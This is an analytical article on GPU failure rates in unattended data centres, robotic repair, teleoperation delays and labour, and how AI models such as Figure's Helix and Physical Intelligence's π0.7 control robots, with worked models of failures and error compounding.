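*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day during a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day, 78% of them caused by hardware. The same rate would interrupt a 100,000-GPU job every 50 minutes, but Meta puts the figure at 18 minutes, so failures seem to grow faster than the number of GPUs. Restarting all 100,000 GPUs takes ten minutes, which would leave only 44% of the time for training. Meta raised this to 80% by restarting only the group of servers with the fault while the others keep training.

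Many interruptions do no permanent damage. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers with 504 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. At least eight were of types that a reset or reboot normally clears. Three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, and Meta traced 37 cases of corrupted calculations to just seven servers. Operators can therefore make a cluster more reliable by leaving out its worst machines.

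The most quoted GPU failure rate, 9% a year, comes from Meta's Llama 3 training run and appears in an AFP report on SpaceDaily. That run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, and Belotti and Chang quote Meta's finding that GPU problems caused 58.7% of them. Over a year, that would be about 10 GPU-caused interruptions per 100 GPUs. The 9% figure therefore almost certainly counts interruptions and overstates how many chips fail permanently.

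Other figures are much lower or much higher. Goedecke passes on an anonymous comment about an academic cluster that lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or under 4% a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2 to 5% a month, and the vendor has to make the repair in many cases. New hardware is even less reliable. According to Patel, operators have to remove about 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs after installation, although some only need plugging in again.

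Even with technicians available, repairs can be slow. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over two and a half years. The average server was available 99.5% of the time. One fault took a server offline for 23 hours until it had rebooted, and a memory error lasted 17 days because no monitoring system prompted a reset. They estimate that larger systems would need 5 to 20% spare capacity to cover such failures.

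### If nobody replaced the failed parts

Suppose a data centre keeps its power, cooling and network, but nobody replaces a failed GPU. If GPUs fail independently at a constant rate *λ* per year, the fraction still working after *t* years is

*e*^(−*λt*).

The result also depends on whether the software keeps using a server after one of its GPUs fails. Modal's system takes the whole machine out of service when one GPU is faulty, which makes sense when a replacement is minutes away. In an unattended data centre, one failure would then take all eight GPUs in a server out of service, and the working fraction would fall to *e*^(−8*λt*).

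The table uses a low rate of 3.7% a year from the academic cluster, a middle rate of 9% from Meta, and a high rate of 24% from the lower end of IBM's monthly range, treated here as a rate per GPU.

| Annual failure rate | Software keeps the other seven GPUs: 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | Software drops the whole server: 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 96% | 89% | 83% | 74% | 41% | 23% |
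| 9% | 91% | 76% | 64% | 49% | 12% | 3% |
| 24% | 79% | 49% | 30% | 15% | 0.3% | Practically zero |

At the middle rate, better software would leave about six times as much capacity after three years. The remaining capacity would still be useful. A large cluster runs many copies of a model, so losing a third of the GPUs reduces the number of copies without making the model less capable.

The later figures may be too high because they assume a constant failure rate, which leaves out wear. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU at five to seven years. It is also optimistic to assume that the network survives. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that 0.051% of the switches that connect servers fail each month, which would be less than 2% over three years. But Patel describes the optical plugs on network cables as less reliable than GPUs and says that staff have to clean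 or replug them all the time. Without staff, nobody would fix these small faults.

Chips would still fail more slowly than power and cooling. A data centre that depends on the grid and diesel would lose power within days, with nearly all its GPUs in working order.

### Microsoft's sealed data centre

In Project Natick, Microsoft tested running a data centre unattended. In 2018 it sank a sealed steel vessel of servers off the coast of Scotland, where no technician could reach them. According to New Atlas' *Microsoft retrieves its experimental underwater data center*, dry nitrogen filled the vessel, and pumps sent seawater through radiators behind the racks. Microsoft raised the vessel on 9 July 2020, after about two years.

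Six of the 855 underwater servers failed (0.7%), compared with eight of 135 (5.9%) in a parallel test on land, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*. Microsoft gives the underwater rate as one-eighth of the rate on land. The benefit is real, but its size is uncertain because there were only 14 failures in total. A 95% confidence interval puts the failure rate on land at about three to 24 times the underwater rate.

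Unlike the other site, the vessel had no oxygen to corrode the parts, little change in temperature and nobody to bump into the equipment, and the experiment could not separate the effects of these differences. The vessel also held ordinary servers and was built for about 240 kW in total, roughly what two current AI racks draw. A sealed building full of GPUs might not do as well, because its chips run much hotter and need far more cooling.

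Microsoft has since shelved Project Natick. The project showed that simple servers can run for two years without repair if their surroundings are dry and stable, but it relied on power and a data link from the shore.

Designers of data centres in orbit face the same problem with fewer options. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) models a 1 MW cluster with about 200 replaceable computing units and assumes that 24 of them (12%) fail and need replacing each year. Robots would carry out about 70 repairs a year and more than 300 planned upgrades, though the cluster could keep running without the upgrades. At the same repair rate, a 100 MW data centre would need about 19 repairs a day.

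### Robots for repair and construction

*Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Microsoft researchers, proposes data centres in which software directs robots to repair the hardware. Microsoft's stated goal covers work from assembling racks to taking them apart. Its researchers have worked on getting robots to handle optical plugs among crowded cables, one of the most frequent repairs.

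Meta is testing robots from Watney Robotics, ABB and Kinova at sites in Iowa and Ohio, according to Techstrong IT. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes trials in which the robots swap cables, switch servers off and on, and remove and reinsert components. They work under supervision and are slower than human technicians. Several sites already use robots that move heavy racks and track inventory, as well as a simple robot finger that presses power buttons. The finger is a cheap way to fix a frozen server that no longer responds to remote commands.

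TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* bases its headline suggestion that robots could replace up to 80% of the human workload on one Meta worker's estimate, not on a measurement. The worker was speaking of some roles and of a cable-swapping system that does not yet work well enough.

Reliability matters at least as much as speed. Turyshev's model requires that no more than about one operation in 1,000 need outside help after the robots have tried again with other tools. The inspection robots at GlobalFoundries' chip plant in Singapore fail about one time in 100 at the easier job of collecting readings. But data-centre hardware suits robots better than the inside of a fab tool does, because servers are nearly identical, slide out on rails and need no vacuum, and a damaged one costs far less than a fab tool.

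Robots have also begun to help build solar farms, which need less attention once built than any other power source. The American power company AES claimed in 2024 that its robot Maximo, which lifts heavy panels onto their frames, could do this step in about half the usual time. People still prepare the ground, bring the panels to the robot, connect the wiring and handle any panels the robot cannot place.

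## Robots operated by people at a distance

Most of the work that people still do in factories, fabs and data centres needs hands on site and judgement about how to use them. In teleoperation, a machine does the physical work while a person elsewhere decides what it should do. This saves no labour in itself, but it gives some idea of what existing machines could do if their controller were as capable as a person.

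### The teleoperation loop

Suppose an operator in an office uses a robot arm to pick up a cup. Cameras on the robot film the cup and the gripper, and force sensors in the wrist or joints may measure how hard the gripper presses. The robot sends the video and any force readings over a network to the operator's screen or virtual-reality (VR) headset. The operator moves a joystick, a hand controller or a small copy of the robot's arm, and software converts the movement into target positions for the robot's joints.

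The robot's own controller drives the motors and enforces limits on speed, force and joint angle, whatever the operator commands. If the connection fails, this controller has to bring the robot to a safe stop, because the operator no longer can.

Delay builds up all the way round the loop. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer team, which collects robot data with the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, gives a simple model:

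*T* = *T*(command) + *T*(processing) + *T*(slowest body part) + *T*(video).

If the command takes 20 milliseconds (ms), processing 30, the gripper 150 and the video 100, the operator sees the result of each movement after 300 ms. A faster arm would not help, because the gripper is the slowest part. Software can also add delay that is easy to miss. Some filters that smooth out shaky hand movements take less than 0.01 ms to compute but make the robot lag by more than 200 ms.

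### What slows the operator down

Maniformer measured the effect of delay by having operators move a simulated arm to a target 2 cm across. This took about 13 seconds with almost no delay, 26 seconds with an extra 200 ms and 62 seconds with an extra 800 ms. Each second of delay therefore added roughly a minute, as if the operator had stopped about 60 times to wait for an up-to-date picture. Reducing the total delay below about 100 ms made little difference.

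Driving tolerates somewhat more delay. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten volunteers steered a simulated wheeled robot along a route, and their speed and accuracy first fell significantly when the delay rose from 200 to 300 ms. Long delays do the most harm when parts touch. In trials described in *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024), a two-second round trip cut the success rate for fitting a sample into a slot from 90% to 65%, a difference of about five attempts in 20. An unreliable connection can be as bad as a slow one. In the simulations in *TEAR* (2026), severe data loss reduced the success rate, which is a reason to give the robot some ability to act without its operator.

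Even with a good connection, handling objects remotely is much slower than doing it by hand. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) compares bare hands with several ways of controlling the same pair of robot arms. The operators had at least three months' experience. The table gives average times for five of the ten tasks and successes for all ten.

| Task | Bare hands | Copy of the arm, with force feedback | Copy of the arm, no force feedback | VR | Force feedback and learned guidance |
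|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take out and uncap a pen | 7 s | 36 s | 42 s | 52 s | 31 s |
| Fold a towel | 22 s | 198 s | 179 s | 234 s | 157 s |
| Pass a cup between arms | 8 s | 77 s | 89 s | 98 s | 60 s |
| Pick up a spoon | 19 s | 192 s | 231 s | 328 s | 174 s |
| Scoop soybeans | 12 s | 54 s | 62 s | 70 s | 44 s |
| Successes in 400 attempts | 397 | 360 | 328 | 309 | 394 |

Without the learned guidance, teleoperation took about 4 to 17 times as long as working with bare hands. Force feedback, which lets the operator feel resistance through the control arm, raised the success rate from 82% to 90%, but the work was still slow. Much of the slowness must therefore have other causes, such as clumsy grippers, poor depth perception and the effort of moving a robot's arm by moving one's own.

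Better control on the robot can partly make up for the missing sense of touch. In the Maniformer experiments, operators used a robot to open doors, wipe whiteboards and carry boxes. They succeeded in 80 to 87% of attempts when the arm rigidly followed the commanded position, and in all attempts when it yielded slightly on contact. Yielding also reduced the peak force on the door from 120 to 35 newtons.

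A camera also shows less of the surroundings than a person in the room would see, and the operator may have to stop work to turn it. In another Maniformer test, operators took 36 seconds to pick an object off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot when they controlled each body part in turn with hand controllers. They took 17 seconds when software moved the waist and the headset steered the robot's head and base, which let them look, drive and reach at once. But people felt discomfort after only about 19 minutes on average in a headset, compared with 62 minutes at an ordinary screen.

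Early timings can understate how fast an operator will eventually work. Six Maniformer operators multiplied their hourly output by 2 to 4.5 over five to seven weeks. Purpose-built equipment also narrows the gap with working by hand. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues, 2026), 16 people guided the same instrument to five targets in an eye-surgery simulator, both by hand and through a robot. Everyone reached every target both ways. The median time was 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds through the robot, and it was still falling after four practice trials.

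### Nuclear sites, the seabed, surgery and heavy machines

Companies and governments have long accepted this slowness in places where people cannot safely go. In the late 1940s, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory built manipulators for handling radioactive material from behind a thick wall. Mechanical linkages carried the operator's hand movements to tongs on the other side and the resistance back, so the operator could feel when the tongs touched something.

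Later machines have done much more delicate work. At JET, an experimental fusion reactor in England, operators used a two-armed remote manipulator to replace thousands of tiles lining the reactor. Similar maintenance inside chip-making machines still needs technicians, but JET's engineers had special tools and a full-size replica to practise on. Remote work is far slower in unfamiliar surroundings. At the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, operators needed about two months in 2024 to retrieve the first sample of melted fuel, which weighed less than a gram.

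Undersea vehicles do heavier work. A large one is about the size of a van and hangs from a ship by a cable that carries power and video. Pilots on the ship use its hydraulic arms to turn valves, plug in connectors and cut pipes far deeper than divers can reach. In 2010 such vehicles helped cap BP's leaking Macondo oil well, 1,500 metres down in the Gulf of Mexico. Manufacturers make the job easier by giving seabed equipment large handles and standard sockets, much as SEMI now proposes for chip tools. Each vehicle typically needs at least two people on shift, as well as the ship's crew.

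Surgical robots are the most widespread precise manipulators under direct human control. The surgeon normally sits at a console a few metres from the patient, while staff at the bedside insert and change the instruments. Some surgeons have operated from much farther away. *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology*, a review of published cases, lists 29 kidney-tumour operations in China over a median distance of 187 km. The operations took a median of 67 minutes, with a total delay of 176 ms. Another Chinese team treated six patients across 3,000 km with a delay of 171 ms. Signals in optical fibre take only about 30 ms to travel 3,000 km and back, so most of the delay probably came from the equipment. Distance on Earth is therefore a fairly small obstacle to teleoperation if the network is good.

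Telesurgery gives patients access to a distant specialist, but it does not reduce the number of surgeons needed. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* reports an 18-patient trial in which a local surgeon stood by at a second console to take over immediately if the system failed.

Cranes and excavators suit teleoperation well because they already work through levers and hydraulics. Ports operate cranes remotely, as described earlier, and mining companies use remotely operated loaders underground, where rock may fall. Japanese contractors have used remote excavators and dump trucks since the 1990s to clear volcanic debris at Mount Unzen. An operator at a screen can't feel the machine tilt or hear the engine strain, so digging is usually slower than from the cab. But the same operator can switch to another machine while the first one waits for a truck.

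### Household robots and hidden operators

Several companies now sell or plan to sell humanoid robots for general work, and some of these companies rely on remote human operators for tasks the robots' software cannot yet do. The best-known example is NEO, a 30 kg household robot that the Norwegian-American company 1X offers for $20,000 or $499 a month.

Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO in October 2025 while an operator in a VR headset controlled it. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes Stern's report that NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. DroneXL (2025) reports that NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a refrigerator and five minutes to load three glasses and some dishes into the dishwasher, and that it did none of the tasks by itself. A person might load those dishes in half a minute,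 so NEO was about as slow, relative to a person, as the laboratory arms.

Stern tried a predecessor of the 2026 model, according to Notebookcheck. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes newer hands with touch sensing and force control, which may improve on those times. But in October 2026 the Russian magazine Computerra reported that NEO was on sale and that an operator in a VR headset still controlled it. Owners schedule the sessions, and 1X does not let NEO pick up anything very heavy, hot or sharp (Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*).

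1X is open about its operators, but viewers often cannot tell who is controlling a robot in a demonstration. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from the American company Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous, and one was partly labelled. Five gave no indication, and the last could not be checked. A robot and a person can also share control. The Information describes a small robot that walked up to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on stage. It had learned in simulation to balance and walk by itself, but a hidden person from Disney, which developed it, chose where it went and when.

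The Japanese company Telexistence uses remote operators as a backup. Its robots restock drinks in the back rooms of more than 300 convenience stores in Japan, while about 60 workers in Manila monitor them around the clock (Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*). When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a VR headset and uses the robot to pick it up. RoboHorizon's *Japan's Store Robots Get Human Pilots From Afar* (2025) puts the failure rate at about 4% and reports that one worker can monitor up to 50 robots. An older article by NVIDIA, whose chips the robots use, claims a failure rate of less than 2%.

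These figures allow an estimate of the labour saved. If the 60 workers have 40-hour weeks, about 14 are on duty at any moment. Each then covers about 21 robots, assuming one robot per store. The 60 workers together work about 340 hours a day. Oitzman, in The Robot Report, writes that each robot replaces one to three hours of store work a day, or 300 to 900 hours for 300 robots. At the low end of that range, the robots save no human hours. They could still save money, since RoboHorizon puts the workers' pay at only $250 to $315 a month. The robots also relieve a staff shortage in Japan.

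### How many robots one operator can cover

Suppose a robot works by itself for an hour on average and then needs three minutes of help. Each robot takes up three minutes of every 63, so one operator can cover at most 63/3 = 21 robots. In general the limit is

*N* = (*w* + *h*)/*h*,

where *w* is the average time a robot works between requests and *h* is the average time an operator spends on each one. The operator also has to work out what has happened. If that takes an extra minute each time, the limit falls from 21 robots to 16.

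An operator with 21 robots would have no spare time, and more than one robot can need help at the same time. The table shows what happens if requests arrive at random and their lengths vary randomly around three minutes.

| Robots per operator | Operator busy | Average wait for help | Share of time each robot works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 40 seconds | 94% |
| 10 | 46% | 2 minutes | 92% |
| 15 | 67% | 4 minutes | 89% |
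| 20 | 84% | 8 minutes | 84% |
| 30 | 99% | 28 minutes | 66% |

A shelf-stocking robot can wait eight minutes for help, so 20 robots per operator may be acceptable, but a truck blocking a road needs help sooner. The usual way to shorten waits is to let a group of operators share all the robots, as Waymo does with its cars. Ten operators sharing 150 robots would answer in about 15 seconds on average, compared with four minutes if each operator had 15 separate robots. Sharing does not help when one cause stops many machines at once, as the San Francisco power cut did.

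Laboratory measurements suggest that some robots already need less help than the one in the example. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports how long single robots ran and how much human time they needed while practising four tasks. The robot that handled test tubes needed 42 seconds of help in about 23 minutes, and the one that handled a disk needed 21 seconds in 41 minutes. If these rates held for more robots, ten would occupy an operator for 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task, and one operator could support at most about 30 to 120 robots. According to the paper, such averages do not show how often several robots would need help at once.

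When a robot like NEO cannot do a task by itself, an operator can control only one robot at a time. If teleoperation takes eight times as long as working by hand, a robot saves human hours only when it does more than seven-eighths of the job alone. Fleets also need other staff. *Robots don't run themselves* (Bower, 2026) lists field technicians and quality checkers alongside teleoperators, though Bower's company supplies such workers and has an interest in demand for them.

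### Binder's argument about hardware

These operators could one day be AI models. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that this would be enough to automate most physical work. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do the cognitive work humans do. Binder points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material, build structures under the sea and perform surgery, and concludes that hardware "is not the bottleneck".

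A teleoperator receives only what the robot's cameras and sensors transmit, and affects the world only through the commands sent back. If the robot folds a shirt this way, its sensors and actuators must be good enough for folding that shirt. An AI model that received the same images and chose its commands as well as the operator did could fold the shirt with the same robot, so automating the task would require only a good enough controller.

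This argument is sound for any task that someone has done by teleoperation. In the comparison with bare hands, operators with no force feedback still completed about four-fifths of the attempts, which is evidence against the common objection that robots cannot do manual work without a human sense of touch.

A robot's performance under remote control is a lower bound on what it can do, because a poor interface can limit that performance. Learned guidance raised the success rate of the same arms from 90% to over 98%. *TypeTele* (2025) describes a robot hand that could not use scissors, a spray bottle or a heavy kettle when it copied the operator's finger positions, but managed all three when the operator could use a set of suitable grips instead. An AI model running on the robot would also avoid the network delay, and could move every joint at once without tiring.

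A successful demonstration doesn't show how fast the robot could work or how long it would last. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous running. At one-eighth of human speed, it would need 8,000 hours, or about 11 months. AI control might make the robot faster, but the two-minute shirt demonstration doesn't show by how much. The slower the robot is, the longer its motors and fingers have to last before it pays for itself, and a demonstration of a few minutes is no evidence that they would.

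Success at one task is also not much of a guide to tasks nobody has tried. NEO's chores involve light objects at room temperature, so they are weak evidence that it could free a seized bolt or replace a pump. The work at JET and on the seabed is better evidence that machines can do repairs, but those machines were purpose-built and often worked on equipment that engineers had adapted for them, with crews nearby to maintain them and change their tools. They are stronger evidence for Binder's broader claim that people could build suitable machines for most jobs than for the idea that today's general-purpose robots are already good enough.

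Binder's other large assumption is an AI that can do every remote job, which would include operating NEO. A person who guides NEO's hand towards a glass has handled thousands of glasses, can tell from a slight wobble that one is about to slip, and knows what to do if it breaks. Most of the difficulty in replacing that person with an existing AI model is matching their judgement and timing.

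## AI models as the controllers of robots

A single AI model can rarely match both the judgement and the timing of a teleoperator. Large models understand scenes well but respond too slowly, so most developers divide the work between a large model and a smaller, faster one.

### A slow planner and a fast policy

Suppose someone asks a robot to clear a table. A planner, usually a language model that can also interpret images, uses camera images of the table to choose a step, such as putting the blue cup in the sink. Another network, called a policy, turns that step and the latest images into movements. The planner then checks whether the cup is in the sink and chooses the next step.

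The humanoid maker Figure published an early version of this design in February 2025. *Helix* describes a planner that summarises the scene and the goal as a set of numbers, and a policy that converts them into movements 200 times a second. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version with a third network underneath that keeps the robot balanced. In this version, the policy takes in images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips and the positions of all the joints, and controls the whole body, from the legs to individual fingers.

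Google DeepMind offers the planner as a separate model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner that interprets video, calls on other software and coordinates several robots. On the same day in July, DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a humanoid's whole body, although its dexterity still lagged, according to *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026). In November, DeepMind followed it with a version meant to improve dexterity, reliability and safety. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls this version the company's most capable vision-language-action model.

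### What has to stay on the robot

The planner is the easiest part to move to a data centre. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026) explain in *Where Does a Robot Think* that it updates only a few times a second, and that the policy can keep following the last plan until the next one arrives. The loop that drives the motors runs hundreds of times a second, which is too fast to depend on a network, so it has to stay on the robot, along with the safety functions that a teleoperated robot also needs.

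Companies disagree about where to run the policy. Figure runs everything on the robot. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up that makes models for other companies' robots, runs its π0.7 model on a single data-centre GPU. The model can run remotely because it sends the robot a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, to carry out while it waits for the next.

Some models need more computing power than any computer a robot could carry can provide. Nvidia's DreamZero generates a video of what should happen next and works out the movements from that. It needs two data-centre GPUs to do this about seven times a second. Chiam and colleagues estimate that these GPUs have about 20 times the computing power of Nvidia's best robot computer, which would therefore manage roughly one update every three seconds.

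In a test of how many robots could share a GPU, one Nvidia B300 GPU running DreamZero could serve seven. Each chunk of actions lasted 1.6 seconds, and 99% of chunks arrived within 1.16 seconds. The test assumed a network delay of only 10 milliseconds, so the GPU would have to be close to the robots, perhaps in the same building. It also used a shortened calculation and did not measure whether the robots would still do their tasks well.

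Figures from Chiam and colleagues suggest that a data-centre GPU on the robot itself, drawing 1.3 kW, would empty a humanoid's 2 kWh battery in about an hour and a half, although they write that it would "flatten the battery in minutes". The GPU's need for liquid cooling and a rack is a more serious obstacle.

Running the policy remotely already works. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes customers from Japan to Switzerland, most of whose robots received their movements from the company's servers, though some had trouble with their network connections. Smaller models may make this unnecessary for some jobs. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, Multiverse Computing has shrunk an older Physical Intelligence model by 60%, so that it fits on a robot computer with 8 GB of memory. The smaller model scored 30.8% on the public benchmark MolmoSpaces,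 which is low but higher than the original's 20.5%.

### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a vision-language model, which has already learned from the internet what cups and sinks look like. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 by adding an "action expert" with 860 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

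At each update, the model receives the camera images, the instruction and the current joint positions. It cuts each image into small patches and converts the patches, words and positions into lists of numbers that the network can process together. The action expert then outputs a chunk of target joint positions. For a two-armed robot with 14 joints in total, each receiving 50 target positions a second, a one-second chunk contains 50 × 14 = 700 numbers.

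The chunk must be a single consistent movement. Suppose half the people who demonstrated a task moved the cup to the left of a vase and half moved it to the right. A model trained to output the average would drive the cup straight into the vase. Physical Intelligence's models avoid this with a method called flow matching. During training, software takes a demonstrated chunk *A* and a set of random numbers *ε*, and mixes them:

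*x* = (1 − *s*)*ε* + *sA*,

where *s* is between 0 and 1. The model sees *x*, *s* and the robot's inputs, and learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement. If the demonstrated angle for one joint is 30° and the random number is 10°, the halfway mixture is 20° and the correct prediction is +20°. When the robot is working, the software starts from fresh random numbers and follows the model's predictions in a few small steps. Depending on where it starts, it arrives at a movement to the left or one to the right, and very seldom at one in between.

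Longer chunks let the robot keep moving through longer delays, but they make it slower to react. If a glass starts to slip just after the camera takes the picture for a one-second chunk, the model cannot respond until the next chunk. Neighbouring chunks can also conflict, with the old one sending the robot left of a vase and the new one sending it right. Developers deal with this by starting each calculation before the current chunk runs out and making the new chunk continue from the movements the robot has already committed to.

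### Learning from people and from practice

Most policies first learn by imitation. People teleoperate a robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the model until its sequences of actions resemble theirs. This teaches the model what to do in situations the operators reached, but skilled operators seldom drop things, so the training data contains few examples of how to recover.

Small errors can therefore grow. Suppose a policy makes *T* decisions in a task and has a probability *ε* of straying from the demonstrated path at each one. On average, it makes about *εT* decisions off the path if it always returns at once, and about *εT*²/2 if it never returns. With 100 decisions and a probability of 0.1%, these averages are 0.1 and 5.

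Reinforcement learning lets the model practise and learn from the results. In one common approach, another network estimates the chance of finishing the task from the current position. If a new grip raises that estimate from 70% to 85%, training makes the model more likely to use it in similar situations, and less likely if the estimate falls. Physical Intelligence published a method of this type in November 2025. On some of its hardest tasks, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

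Researchers disagree about how much of this practice can take place in simulation. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that simulated data alone cannot prepare a model for the complexity of the real world. But Figure trained its balance network entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 environments in parallel. The task probably explains the difference, because a simulator can predict how a rigid body with motors will fall much more accurately than how a towel will crumple between two fingers.

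Teleoperated demonstrations also take a lot of human time. Several companies now train their models mainly on recordings of people. Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026) describes a model from the video company Runway that learns mostly from video filmed from a bystander's viewpoint. Figure is collecting a much larger dataset of human behaviour, called Index, which grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, equivalent to recording 2,100 people around the clock.

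People also remain involved after the general training. Physical Intelligence's customers collect demonstrations of their own task, train the model on them, test it and use the failures to decide what to demonstrate next. Typical problems were an inside-out garment and a part that landed in the wrong position. The robot maker Almond needed only four days to get its two-armed robot to smooth the edges of spacers used in the robot's own assembly, but each new job still takes some human work before the robot can do it alone.

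### Results in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) identifies the biggest challenge in robotics as generalisation, the ability to do even a simple task in a new place or with new objects. A policy that folds towels perfectly on one laboratory table may fail on a lower table or with a striped towel.

Figure ran the largest published test of this with a humanoid. In September 2026 it tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. They succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version trained without the Index recordings had a 9% success rate.

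华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* describes strict rules. To pass the tidying task, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, with no partial credit, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. Figure had collected no data in the homes, and checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the training data for these tasks. But it had trained the robot on the same three tasks elsewhere. The test therefore measured whether known skills transfer to new places, and gives little evidence about tasks the robot has never practised.

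The comparison with 9% probably exaggerates the value of the recordings, because the weaker version started from random parameters. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from an existing vision-language model, as most robot models do, and a version that started the same way would have performed better. The 56% is still impressive, because Helix 2.5 matched the success rate that Helix 02 reached in a single home where Figure had collected training data, and did so with half as much data for each task.

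The robots also worked fairly fast. 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that one tidied a room in about a minute and a half, and tried again from a different angle when it failed to pick up the last item. Folding four towels took just over five minutes, or about 80 seconds each. In the earlier comparison of teleoperation methods, people needed 22 seconds to fold a towel with bare hands and 157 to 234 seconds through robot arms. The towels and robots were different, but an AI model may already fold towels faster than a remote operator.

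There is also some evidence of transfer to new tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model used kitchen appliances it had not seen in training, and folded laundry with a type of robot for which the company had no folding data. The company describes these results as "the first signs" of an ability to recombine skills. On familiar tasks, π0.7 did as well as models the company had trained specifically for each one.

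### How errors compound

A robot that nearly always gets each step right can still fail often at a long task. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

of the time. If the robot notices and corrects a share *r* of its errors, the chance that a task of *n* steps succeeds becomes

*P* = [1 − *q*(1 − *r*)]ⁿ,

where *q* is the chance that a step goes wrong at first. Correcting four errors in five raises the success rate of the 20-step task from 82% to 96%.

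| Success per step | 20 steps, no recovery | 20 steps, 80% of errors corrected | 100 steps, no recovery | 100 steps, 80% of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 82% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.6% | 90% | 98% |

Recovery helps only if the robot detects the error and can undo it. A robot can recover from dropping a towel but not from dropping an egg. Errors also tend to repeat, since a robot that cannot see a glass toy because of glare will probably miss it on the next attempt too.

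Figure's result looks better when measured per toy. If the tidying task had the average success rate of 56%, and each attempt involved 14 toys, the robot handled about 96% of the toys correctly. At 99%, it would tidy the whole room in 87% of attempts.

The same calculation shows how far a robot is from working a shift by itself. If each step takes ten seconds and 99% of steps succeed, the robot needs help every 17 minutes on average. If it corrects 80% of its errors, it needs help every 83 minutes. To average eight hours between interventions, it can leave an error uncorrected in only one step in 2,880. To have a 90% chance of finishing an eight-hour shift without help, it can do so in only about one step in 27,000.

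Companies seldom publish how long their robots run between human interventions. A packaging company quoted by Physical Intelligence says only that reliability improved significantly with each generation of models. In 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that one of its robots had made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and that another had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. A single long run is weak evidence of the average time between interventions. A robot that needed help every 40 minutes on average would run for two hours without it about 5% of the time, and a company that films many runs can show the best one.

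### Holson's Humanoid Olympic Games

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of household challenges for humanoid robots. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the tasks ranged from opening a door with a round knob to using a key and buttoning a dress shirt, and Holson thought at the time that home robots were 15 years away.

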